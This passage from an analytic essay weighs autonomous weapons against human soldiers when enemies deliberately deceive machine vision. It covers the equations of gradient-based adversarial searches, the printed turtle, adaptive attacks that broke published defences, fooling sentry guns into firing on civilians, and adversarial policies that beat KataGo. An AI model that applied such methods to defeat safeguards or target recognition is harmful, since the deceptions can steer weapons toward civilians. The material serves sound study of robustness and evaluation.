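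The sceptics' strongest argument is about cost. Zhang and colleagues also had a drone film a Jeep with and without printed patterns designed to confuse detection software. The patterns had cut detection almost to zero in digital trials, but outdoors they stopped working once the drone climbed above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer pick them up. Hiding something from a surveillance aircraft at realistic distances might require patterns the size of football fields, which no vehicle can carry. Cheap metal reflectors a foot wide did lower the score of a model that detects vehicles in radar images, from 57 percent to 32, but they show up as bright spots and could prompt an analyst to look more closely. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that older methods of hiding are often cheaper and work better.

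That conclusion applies to aircraft that search for a valuable object from far away, using several kinds of sensor and a person who reviews each detection. A sentry gun at a checkpoint, or a small drone in its last seconds of flight, engages targets close enough that a printed pattern might still be legible, and no person reviews its detections. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for later research, so their findings apply mostly to an enemy who wants to hide.

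Repeated tries can help either side. If each new disguise has a 2 percent chance of working, then after 50 disguises the enemy has a 64 percent chance of having found at least one that works, and after 100 the chance is 87 percent. He may lose a crew with each failure, but he can see which of his vehicles come back. The weapon also gets more than one look. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a pattern works 99 percent of the time, a video system would still identify the vehicle correctly once every 3.3 seconds, or about once in a hundred frames. This assumes that the frames are independent, but successive pictures of the same painted roof are not, because a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next.

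*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey of the research, warns that the threat model describes a hypothetical attacker who may have little in common with real ones. The threat model also limits what a result means. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act in the physical world, argues that success rates for attackers with different abilities or objectives cannot be compared directly. For example, how often a pattern hides a tank from a recognition system doesn't show how often a pattern could make the system mistake a bus for a tank.

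### To hide, to waste fire, to redirect it

Most published tricks help someone avoid detection. Soldiers might wear a fabric pattern that keeps the software from registering them as people. A weapon fooled this way holds its fire, which is a military failure but doesn't kill the wrong person. A defender like Arkin, whose claim is about civilian deaths, can therefore concede every such demonstration. Doing so may still weaken the case for adopting these weapons, since an army has little reason to buy a humane weapon that can't find the enemy.

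A weapon designed to be cautious gives the enemy another way to avoid attack. Kwik imagines a weapon that does not attack when it counts too many civilians near the target. An enemy could trick the software into detecting dozens of civilians on an empty roof, and the weapon would cancel the strike. If a robot holds its fire whenever a target is unclear, as Arkin wants, the enemy will try to make targets hard to identify.

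The enemy may try to make the weapon use up its ammunition on something else instead of hiding from it. In the Vietnam War, communist troops played recordings of vehicles next to microphones that American aircraft had dropped along jungle trails, and bombers attacked jungle where there were no guerrillas. An enemy who does this need not care what the weapon hits, as long as it misses him. Kwik gives an example from the Second World War, when Britain fed Germany false intelligence reports that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. He presumes that the British wanted only to draw the bombs away from military targets. The British case involved no autonomous weapon, so this danger to civilians is much older than machine vision.

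The third aim is to make the weapon strike civilians or its own side. This is harder because, as Kwik notes, the more specific the result an enemy wants, the less he can rely on getting it. To turn a weapon against its owner's tanks, he may need a backdoor with a special trigger, since otherwise the owner would notice early that its weapons tended to destroy one another. Causing mistakes of any kind is easier, and unpredictable failures may be enough to make the owner lose faith in the weapon and withdraw it.

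### When civilian deaths help the enemy

In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), a post for the Lieber Institute, a centre on the law of war at West Point, Kwik imagines an occupying army that guards a town with automatic sentry guns. The guns have never shot a villager. Then a vendor hands out turtle figurines at the market, and the guns kill dozens of people on their way home. The enemy had printed a pattern on the shells that makes the software classify the figurines as rifles. Public anger forces the army to retire the guns, and it takes weeks to discover why they fired.

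The story is fiction, but researchers at MIT made such a turtle in 2017, and it fooled a Google image classifier. Kwik thinks the massacre could happen with present technology. That goes further than the evidence, because the researchers could test their turtle on the classifier as they worked, while the enemy in the story would have to fool guns it doesn't own.

An enemy gains from a plan like this only in some wars. The weapon's owner must stand to lose votes, allies or local support when civilians die. An army that shells towns on purpose has already lost its reputation. The enemy must also avoid the blame, at least for a while, as in Kwik's story, where the truth comes out after the guns have gone. And the enemy must be willing to sacrifice those particular civilians. A government that defends its own towns will rarely want this, and insurgents who depend on the villagers for food and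 shelter would take a large risk.

These conditions best fit an occupation or a counterinsurgency. Arkin would keep his robots out of counterinsurgencies, and Heller considers the weapons more promising in the air and at sea than in dense cities. They had other reasons for these limits, but the limits also leave an enemy much less opportunity to turn the weapons against civilians. A state that ignores the limits can't rely on Arkin's and Heller's arguments without also addressing such an enemy.

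Civilians may also die when an enemy hides among them, even if he would prefer that they lived, because the weapon's owner may respond by loosening its settings. Suppose that ten launchers drive among 90 civilian lorries, and that the weapon can tell them apart until the enemy disguises the launchers as lorries. If the owner keeps the old settings, the weapon attacks nothing and harms no civilians. If the owner is desperate enough to tell it to attack lorries, nine out of ten vehicles it destroys will be civilian. Such an order would be unlawful, but an owner under fire may move some way towards it, for instance by letting the weapon fire on a weaker match.

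Soldiers would see the same disguised launchers, and their commanders would be tempted in the same way. The soldiers would do better than the weapon only if they could still recognise some of the launchers, perhaps because a driver behaves oddly or a lorry sits too low on its axles.

### Whose attack it is

The law of war permits ruses. If a ruse sends a bomb off course, the bombing normally remains the attack of whoever dropped the bomb, who must have taken precautions to protect civilians. Kwik thinks that whether these duties should pass to the enemy who fooled the weapon depends mainly on what that enemy could foresee. He considers handing out the turtles an attack on civilians and possibly a war crime. Making a swarm of drones waste its shots is also an attack, in his view, if the enemy can expect some of the shots to hit people nearby. This goes further than the Oslo Manual, a 2020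 statement of the law by a group of experts, which leaves the attacker's duties with the weapon's owner if the enemy foresees indiscriminate fire but doesn't intend it.

Hiding from the weapon is less likely to count as an attack, because it makes violence less likely. Kwik also doubts that it is perfidy to make the software label a soldier as a Red Cross worker, because he reads the rule against perfidy as protecting human trust, and a machine only executes its program. His view is preliminary, but if states adopt it, an enemy could use a trick on machines that would be illegal against soldiers, and would have one more reason to do so.

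If the enemy is treated as the attacker, the market killings may not count as a breach by the army that owned the guns. The guns could then satisfy Heller's legal standard but fail Arkin's, which counts dead civilians. Under Kwik's scheme, the owner must still keep monitoring its weapons and make them resist deceptions that it can foresee and identify. Kwik cites the weapons lawyer William Boothby, who holds that an owner must do everything feasible to keep a weapon robust against known kinds of cyber interference that would make its fire indiscriminate. An army might therefore be blameless the first time the turtle deception caused a massacre, but it would have a much harder time defending a second massacre caused the same way.

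### The break-even share

Take the invented scores from the range test again, with the machine wrong 2 percent of the time and the soldier 12. Now let a share *q* of the targets carry a deception that makes the machine wrong 90 percent of the time, which is also an invented figure. The machine's overall error is

0.02(1 − *q*) + 0.90*q* = 0.02 + 0.88*q*

If the deception has no effect on soldiers, their error stays at 0.12. The machine's error reaches that level when 0.88*q* = 0.10, which gives *q* = 0.114, or 11.4 percent of targets.

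Perhaps the deception works on soldiers too, but less often, and makes them wrong 30 percent of the time. Their error becomes

0.12(1 − *q*) + 0.30*q* = 0.12 + 0.18*q*

and the two are equal when 0.70*q* = 0.10, or *q* = 14.3 percent. Soldiers who fall for the trick 30 percent of the time have therefore given the machine less than three extra percentage points of room.

| Share of targets with the deception | Machine's error | Soldier's error, if unaffected | Soldier's error, if fooled 30% of the time |
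|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 12.0% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| 15% | 15.2% | 12.0% | 14.7% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 12.0% | 15.6% |
| 50% | 46.0% | 12.0% | 21.0% |

The general case needs four numbers. Let *a* be the machine's error on ordinary targets and *b* the soldier's, with *a* smaller than *b*. Let *d*ₘ and *d*ₛ be their errors on targets that carry the deception. The machine's lead, meaning the soldier's error minus the machine's, is

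(1 − *q*)(*b* − *a*) + *q*(*d*ₛ − *d*ₘ)

This is a straight line in *q*. It starts at *b* − *a*, the lead on ordinary targets, and ends at *d*ₛ − *d*ₘ when every target carries the deception. A line that starts above zero stays above zero all the way only if it also ends above zero. So a machine that leads on ordinary inputs leads at every *q* only if *d*ₘ is smaller than *d*ₛ, that is, only if deception fools it less often than it fools soldiers. If deception fools the machine more often, the lead disappears at

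*q*\* = (*b* − *a*) / [ (*b* − *a*) + (*d*ₘ − *d*ₛ) ]

A static benchmark measures the lead at *q* = 0. There the second term vanishes, so the benchmark can't measure *d*ₘ or *d*ₛ, however many trials the testers run. Better benchmark scores also do little to raise the break-even point, *q*\*. If developers eliminated the machine's ordinary errors, *q*\* would rise from 14.3 percent to 16.7 percent. If they instead left those errors alone and reduced the machine's error rate on deceptive targets from 90 percent to 60 percent, *q*\* would rise to 25 percent.

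The calculation treats all mistakes alike, so a commander needs a separate one for each kind. If the deception hides vehicles, he can use the break-even share to judge when soldiers would miss fewer of them, but not to judge civilian deaths. To compare those, *a* and *b* must be the rates at which the machine and the soldier mistake a civilian for a fighter, and *q* must be the share of civilians who carry the deception. If *a* and *b* were 2 and 12 percent, which would be terrible rates for either, the enemy would have to give turtles to 114 of every 1,000 people at the market to cancel the machine's advantage over soldiers who see only a turtle.

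### A different trick for each opponent

So far the machine and the soldier have faced the same deception equally often, but a sensible enemy would deceive them differently. He would print patterns to fool the machine, and he might fake a surrender or dress his men as farmers to fool soldiers. If testers design a pattern for the software and then show it to soldiers, the soldiers will resist it very well, but this doesn't show how well they would resist a deception designed for them.

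The machine and the soldier therefore each need their own *d* and *q*. The machine's error is *a* + *q*ₘ(*d*ₘ − *a*), and the soldier's is *b* + *q*ₛ(*d*ₛ − *b*), where each *d* is the error rate under the trick the enemy would actually use against that opponent. Suppose the pattern still fools the machine 90 percent of the time, but the enemy can put it on only 10 percent of his targets. His best trick against soldiers makes them wrong 60 percent of the time, and he can use it on 30 percent of his targets. The machine's error is then 10.8 percent and the soldier's is 26.4 percent. The machine is wrong less than half as often as the soldier, even though the trick used against it succeeds more often when the enemy can use it.

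A machine that is harder to fool than soldiers can still make more errors overall if the enemy can use his trick against it more often. If the trick makes the machine wrong 50 percent of the time and soldiers 60 percent, but the enemy can use it on 40 percent of targets against the machine and only 10 percent against soldiers, the machine's overall error rate is 21.2 percent and the soldiers' is 16.8 percent.

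How often the enemy can afford to deceive the machine depends on what he is protecting. Suppose hiding a vehicle from the machine costs $50,000 and raises the chance that the machine misses it by 88 percentage points. Hiding is then worth the money for any vehicle he values at more than about $57,000, so he will hide a $10 million launcher but not a $20,000 pickup. If one vehicle in twenty is a launcher, *q* is only 5 percent. Assuming the same trick fools soldiers 30 percent of the time, the machine still does better, missing 6.4 percent of vehicles while the soldier misses 12.9 percent.

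That lead matters little to a commander, because the launchers account for 96 percent of the value of the enemy's vehicles. If the attacker destroys every vehicle it identifies correctly, then out of 100 vehicles the machine would destroy about $7 million worth and soldiers about $37 million. High costs do keep *q* small, but the enemy protects the few targets that matter most to him.

The price per target can also fall abruptly. Much of the cost of a printed pattern comes from designing it, which involves collecting pictures, training a substitute model and testing the result. Once a pattern works, another copy may cost only cloth and ink. An enemy with such a pattern would probably wait months before using it and then put it on nearly every target, so a low *q* early in a war is poor evidence about *q* later. If each copy is also expensive, as with patterns the size of football fields,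 *q* could stay low permanently.

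## How machine vision fails under deliberate search

The break-even calculation assumed a deception that makes the machine wrong 90 percent of the time. Research on image recognition shows how an attacker can find deceptions that work at least that well. Most of these results come from laboratories where the attacker had a copy of the software to practise on, and people still disagree about how well they carry over to a battlefield.

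### Searching instead of sampling

A neural network learns to classify pictures by adjusting a large set of numbers, its weights, until its answers match the labels on its training examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that such networks classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a particular wrong answer. If *x* is the picture, *r* the change and *l* the wrong answer, the problem is to

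minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*

where ‖*r*‖ measures the size of the change and *x* + *r* must still be a valid picture. They found a change that caused a mistake for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. In one demonstration AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a whole series of altered photographs as ostriches, although a person could barely see any difference from the originals.

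Random noise harms machine vision much less than changes found by deliberate search. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the software still got 51 percent right. Changes found by search reduced its accuracy to zero, though they were about a sixteenth as large. The researchers describe the failures as "pockets" that random sampling near a picture is unlikely to hit. The 10,000 clean trials on the range were unlikely to find such failures for the same reason.

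Most later work fixes the size of the change and looks for the worst result within that limit. The loss *L* from the range test is no use for this, because it is always 0 or 1 and gives the searcher no sign that he is getting closer. Researchers therefore use a graded loss, ℓ, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. If the network gives the correct answer 98 percent, the loss is 0.02, and if it gives it 1 percent, the loss is 4.6. The attacker's problem is to

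maximise ℓ(*x* + *δ*, *y*) subject to |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*

This is a smooth version of the maximum in worst-case error, where the set *A*(*x*) is very small. A common limit is *ε* = 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 of 256 brightness levels.

Calculus gives the slope of the loss for every pixel, meaning how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. Training uses slopes of the same kind to change the weights so that the loss falls. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture so that the loss rises:

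*x*ₖ₊₁ = Proj( *x*ₖ + *α* · sign(∇ℓ(*x*ₖ, *y*)) )

At each step, the search changes every pixel's value by a small amount *α* in whichever direction increases the loss. Proj then brings any pixel that has changed by more than *ε* from its original value back within that limit. The search may run for a thousand steps (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*).

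Small changes to an image can have a large effect because they all push the network's score the same way. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels and each contributes equally to the score for "launcher". If every pixel changes by *ε* in whichever direction lowers the score, the total effect is 10,000 times that of one pixel. If each pixel changes by *ε* in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel out, and the typical effect is only about 100 times that of one pixel. Real networks are more complicated than a sum over pixels, but one explanation of adversarial inputs is that networks behave enough like such a sum for small changes to add up in this way. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020), a review of the field, reports that no explanation had yet been fully accepted.

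An attacker who doesn't have the target network can practise on another one. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool one small network and then showed them to a second, which got 20 percent of them wrong. Larger random changes caused the second network no errors. When the digits were altered to fool the second network and shown to the first, the error rate was only 7 percent, so the method is unreliable, but it works far better than random changes. Machado and colleagues describe changes that an attacker can compute once and then add to any picture in a collection, often successfully. An enemy could copy such a pattern with little effort.

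### The printed turtle

For a few years these attacks worked mainly on digital images. When researchers photographed printed versions, a change of angle or lighting often undid the effect, which suggested that real systems might be safe.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got round this by putting the changes of angle and lighting into the search. They looked for a colour pattern *x*′ that would do well on average over a distribution *T* of viewing conditions:

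maximise E[ log *P*(*l* | *t*(*x*′)) ], with *t* drawn from *T*

subject to a limit on how different the object may look. Each *t* turns the pattern into a picture of the object from a certain distance and angle, with its own lighting, camera noise and printing errors. *P* is the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer *l*. The computer draws new conditions at each step and adjusts the pattern to work across them.

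Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make a classifier label it "rifle", a target they had picked at random, and took 100 photographs of it from many viewpoints. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. It had recognised a turtle printed without the pattern every time. A baseball with a pattern designed to produce the label "espresso" got that label in 59 photographs, another wrong label in 31 and the right one in 10.

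An attacker who wanted any mistake would therefore have succeeded 98 percent of the time with the turtle and 90 percent with the baseball, while one who needed that particular mistake would have succeeded 82 and 59 percent of the time. This agrees with Kwik's point that specific results are harder to rely on, though 82 percent might be enough for someone trying to fool a sentry gun.

The turtle is weaker evidence about weapons than its fame suggests. The researchers had full access to the network, and the network only had to label a photograph of one object, whereas a weapon has to find its target in a larger scene. They also report that a pattern generally has to be more conspicuous to work under a wider range of conditions. But they did show that earlier patterns failed when the angle changed largely because of the search method, which somebody could improve.

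### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Developers can respond by changing the network or by screening its inputs. They usually test such a defence by running known attacks against it and counting how many succeed. This test has the same weakness as a range test. The inputs are hostile, but if the attacks predate the defence, nobody has redesigned them to beat it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, checked how badly this had misled researchers by testing nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences withstood an attacker who knew the network completely, but none offered a mathematical proof. The three researchers studied each defence and then designed attacks specifically against it, known as adaptive attacks, keeping to the limits its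 designers had set. Seven of the nine defences shared a flaw, and the attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other one partly.

These defences failed because they only hid the slope. If a defence rounds off the input, adds randomness or sends the picture through a very long chain of calculations, the slopes become useless and an ordinary search finds nothing, even though pictures that fool the network still exist. One defence resized each picture by a random amount and added a random border. Its authors reported that under their strongest attack the network was still right on 32.8 percent of the pictures it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed a search over many more of the random variations as computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged the slopes over the variations, much as the turtle's makers had averaged over viewpoints, and accuracy fell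 to zero. Another defence tried to clean each picture before classifying it, and its accuracy under attack fell from a reported 46 percent to 9 percent.

Their paper also lists signs that a test was too weak, which readers of a weapon's test report could look for. An attacker who can change the picture without limit should always succeed, because he can replace it with a different picture. If unlimited attacks sometimes failed, something was wrong with the attacks. Bigger changes should also cause more mistakes than smaller ones, and an attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who doesn't.

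Researchers responded to the criticism by trying adaptive attacks on more of their own new defences. The share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then chose 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and got past every one. They chose the 13 to represent different ideas, not at random, but they reported on every defence they had selected. Twelve of the 13 teams accepted that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

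One of the 13 defences made the network's output jump about at the slightest change to the picture, so the slopes gave an attacker no useful direction. Its developers reported 50.0 percent accuracy under attack for their best version. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the general direction of the slope from 20,000 small random changes, and accuracy fell to 0.16 percent. Another defence was a detector that added noise to each picture and raised an alarm if the network's answer shifted too much. It caught 71.4 percent of altered pictures in its developers' tests. Tramèr and colleagues then made altered pictures whose internal scores resembled those of ordinary pictures from another category. The detector caught none of these, though it did raise alarms on some harmless pictures.

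A third defence was so random that it misclassified unaltered pictures 5 to 10 percent of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until the defence misclassified it. This matters for a weapon that watches video. Zhang and colleagues argued that repeated looks make it hard to hide from a camera, but those looks also give the software more chances to raise a false alarm. If a sentry gun fires the first time it detects a rifle, and wrongly detects one in 5 percent of frames, it has a 79 percent chance of firing at a harmless villager within 30 frames, or about a second of video. This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. A sensible designer would require the software to detect a rifle in several frames before the gun fires, but that would make hiding somewhat easier.

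The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. Designers commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. Work published in 2025 found the same problem with safeguards on language models.

These failures directly affect the break-even share. A state that buys a protected recognition system will have an estimate of *d*ₘ, the machine's error on deceptive inputs, but that estimate will be based on the attacks the testers thought of. In the earlier example, deception makes the soldier wrong 30 percent of the time. If testers put *d*ₘ at 50 percent, the figure originally reported for the first defence against tiny changes to small pictures, they will conclude that the machine keeps its lead until a third of all targets carry the deception. If the true figure is 99.84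 percent, the machine loses its lead once 12.5 percent of targets carry it.

### What has held up

One of the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not break was adversarial training, which teaches the network on attacked pictures. Ordinary training chooses the weights that minimise the average loss. Adversarial training chooses the weights *θ* that solve

minimise over *θ*: E[ max ℓ(*x* + *δ*, *y*) ], with every |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε*

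so the developer looks for the worst version of each training picture and then adjusts the network to classify it correctly. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten categories, a network trained this way was right 47 percent of the time under attack, with *ε* at 0.031. An undefended network of a similar kind scored 95 percent on unaltered pictures. Even the best defence in the group therefore left the network wrong more often than right, when the attacker could change each pixel only slightly.

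Researchers have improved on that figure since 2018, but the main drawbacks remain. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still holds up against adaptive attacks, but scales poorly to large models and makes them less accurate on ordinary pictures. A developer may therefore have to accept a worse score on the range test to make a machine harder to fool, and a buyer who compares only range scores would choose one that is easier to fool.

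The training also protects mainly against the kind of change it used. That limits its value to an army, because a tarpaulin or a coat of paint changes pixels by far more than 8 brightness levels. The developer could also train on pictures of tarpaulins, but only if he anticipated their use.

### Outside the laboratory

The attackers in these studies had advantages that an enemy may lack. In the RAND study, Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who had only partial knowledge of a small CIFAR-10 image classifier, which was 73 percent accurate when not under attack.

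| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Keeping the classifier's weights secret preserved at most ten percentage points of accuracy, and the classifier still got more than four in five pictures wrong. Secrecy may help more in real systems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures in the collection were so alike that the attacker's substitute network closely resembled the original, and Tramèr and colleagues write that the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time. But the RAND team used a method that takes only a single step to increase the classifier's error. An attacker who had the weights and searched repeatedly would probably have pushed accuracy below 8 percent.

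Distance was a greater obstacle than secrecy. The printed patterns in the drone test failed when viewed from higher up, even though the attackers knew the detection software completely. The turtle's makers had overcome changes of angle by including them in the search, and Zhang and colleagues used the same idea for changes of scale, but no search can exploit detail that the camera doesn't record. The finding about distance should therefore last longer than the early doubts about viewing angle. However, a sharper camera would make the patterns legible from farther away, so the weapon's owner could weaken its protection against them by improving its sensors.

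The drone test also showed that such software can work poorly even without an attacker. None of the three detection models had a category for Jeeps, and one of them often labelled the plain Jeep a building, so an enemy who knew this would not have needed a pattern.

Researchers have had more success close up. MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) reports that a team at the Chinese company Tencent made a Tesla's driving software steer the car into the oncoming lane by slightly altering the lane markings on a road. The team physically changed the road to fool a commercial product, but anyone could buy and study that product, which is harder to do with a missile. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* says that attacks from academic research may fail in real situations, but one of the two sources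 it cites for this is the RAND study, so it adds little independent support.

The experiments with voice recordings in the RAND study suggest that an enemy may not need to compute an attack. Software that identifies speakers was right on 82 percent of recordings in Mandarin. An alteration computed by the kind of search described above reduced this to 70 percent, plain static to 56, and a lower sampling rate to 32. Even a 10 percent cut in the sampling rate made the software much less accurate, although a listener could not hear the difference. The comparison is unfair to the computed attack, because its inventors designed it to fool software that transcribes speech, and Zhang and colleagues used it on software that identifies speakers. Still, the success of the crude method supports their view that an enemy will often prefer something cheap and simple. It does not help the case for autonomous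 weapons, since the trick that fooled the software would not have bothered a person.

Some of the reassuring results in the RAND study come from defences tested only against a fixed attack. Retraining the radar model on vehicles with metal reflectors brought its score back to 56 percent, which undid nearly all the damage. But the retrained model was tested with the same reflector in the same place, at the centre of each vehicle, and an enemy would try moving it. In another test, shuffling the pixels before classification made attacks much less effective but reduced ordinary accuracy by 20 percent. Zhang and colleagues left the enemy's next move to later research, though given the record of the 13 defences, it is what a buyer would most want to know about.

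The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. That is plausible for attacks that require breaking into a network and altering the data, but cyber defence does not protect against what the enemy puts in front of the camera.

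### Several sensors at once

Combining different kinds of sensor is a better defense against printed patterns. A pattern that confuses a camera has no effect on radar, and Zhang and colleagues expect three types of sensor to be much harder for an enemy to trick together. If three sensors are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time.

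However, the mistakes may not be independent. Zhang and colleagues discuss an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and a laser scanner. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software reclassified her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact, and each time it discarded its record of her movement, which it needed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

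The pedestrian confused two kinds of sensor at once, without any disguise, because she was an unusual object in an unexpected place. A printed pattern exploits the details of one network, so a second kind of sensor is a good defence against it. But a soldier who crawls along under a pile of branches changes his shape and the way he moves, which both a camera and a laser scanner depend on.

### The Marines and the person detector

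DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a research programme on computed attacks, called GARD, in August 2019. But the best-known story about fooling military vision software comes from a DARPA trial that involved no computed patterns. The defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how Marines used simple disguises and odd ways of moving to reach a person-detection system unnoticed.

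The RAND study's main objections do not apply here. The Marines did not need the network's weights or a substitute network to practise on, and they carried no printed pattern that would blur with distance. They guessed which features the detector used to recognise people and avoided showing them. The story shows, as the turtle did not, that at least one detector had failures ordinary troops could find with little effort.

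The Marines' story can't support an error rate for detectors in general. Suppose eight Marines tried and all eight got through. If their attempts were independent, one could say with 95 percent confidence that such attempts succeed at least 69 percent of the time against that detector in those conditions. But they probably weren't independent, since Marines who train together share ideas. And however many Marines took part, they faced only one detector, built before 2023. People also retell a story like this because it is funny, and a trial in which the software spotted everybody would be less likely to end up in a book.

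The story also does not compare the machine with a soldier. To approach a sentry, the Marines would have used a different trick, such as waiting until he was tired.

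## Machines that beat humans and then lose to an opponent who studies them

Image classifiers learn from pictures that nobody designed to fool them, so it is not very surprising that they fail on pictures that are. Programs that play competitive games train against an opponent that is trying to win, and some have beaten the best human players. A defender of autonomous weapons could cite them as machines that have outperformed people in a contest with an adversary, something a range test lacks. Games also make that claim easy to check, because nobody disputes the score and an attacker can try as often as he likes.

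### Best response and exploitability

A strategy is a complete plan for playing a game. Take a game for two players in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and let *u*(*s*, *t*) be the average payoff to a player who uses strategy *s* against an opponent who uses *t*. The opponent's best response to *s* is whichever *t* makes that payoff lowest. The value of the game, *v*, is the most a player can guarantee himself by playing optimally. Exploitability is the difference between the value and what the player gets against a best response:

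Exploitability(*s*) = *v* − min *u*(*s*, *t*)

where the minimum runs over every strategy *t* open to the opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, a player who picks at random with equal chances guarantees himself an average of 0. Nobody can guarantee more, so *v* is 0. Suppose a tournament has 100 other entrants, of whom 99 always play scissors and one always plays paper. A player who always plays rock beats 99 of them and averages 0.98 points per match. But he loses to the paper player every time they meet, and his exploitability is 1, the highest the game allows. The random player's exploitability is 0, but he averages 0 points against every opponent and finishes far behind the rock player.

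The tournament score averages results over a fixed set of rivals, much as average error is taken over a fixed set of scenes. Exploitability corresponds to worst-case error.

The board game Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can calculate the best response to a strong Go program. Researchers instead train an opponent against the program and record how often that opponent wins. This gives a minimum for the program's exploitability, since a better opponent might win more. If the players take black and white equally often, optimal play wins at least half the games. A program that loses 97 percent of its games against some opponent therefore has an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

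There were good reasons to expect a much lower figure from the best programs. They learn by playing against themselves, and in theory idealised versions of this self-play arrive at a strategy that nobody can exploit. Some researchers had also argued that loops like the one in rock-paper-scissors become rarer in real games as the players get better.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They could run its neural network on any position and see the output but not the weights, so they had less access than the makers of the turtle. KataGo did not learn during the attack, and the attacker could only make legal moves.

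Researchers trained a much smaller network by having it play the Go program KataGo, first against early, weak versions and then against stronger ones as it began to win. The first exploit relied on the rule that a game ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without looking ahead, passed when it evaluated its position as won. The attacker then passed too and won on the count. This worked in 99.9 percent of games, and training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

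Some people objected that a human would have won such games, since human players agree on which stones are dead before they count. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained with. They then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. But in some standoffs the right move is to pass, and the patched program had to throw away its stones instead.

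Repeating the attack on the patched version of KataGo exposed a more serious flaw. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. KataGo is much stronger than any human when it examines 4,096 positions before each move, but the attacker still won 97.3 percent of games against the unpatched program at that setting. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72 percent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected its mistake only one move before it lost the ring.

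The attacker plays Go poorly. A novice among the researchers beat it, and it earned a beginner's rank over more than 2,300 public games on a Go server. Amateurs therefore beat the attacker, even though it beats KataGo, which beats champions.

People could also copy the method. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the server. The expert also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs the same way. The trained attacker did less well than these players against programs it had not been trained against, winning 6.1 percent of its games against one and 3.5 percent against another.

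### Three repairs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a flaw in a Go program should be relatively easy to repair, because the program is far better than any human, the attacker has few legal moves, and the weakness involving rings of stones was already well known. They tested three repairs.

The first defense, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions containing rings. This worked well against the original attacker. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which the program learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat the program. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the old design caused the weakness. They then trained new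 attackers against each repaired program.

| Repair | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on rings (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice on rings (May 2024 version) | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Practice on rings (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
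| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Every attacker except the one in the top row used rings, in sizes or arrangements the program had not learned to handle. That attacker found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from taking back what it needs. The repairs worked against the old attack but failed against a new one, as did the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

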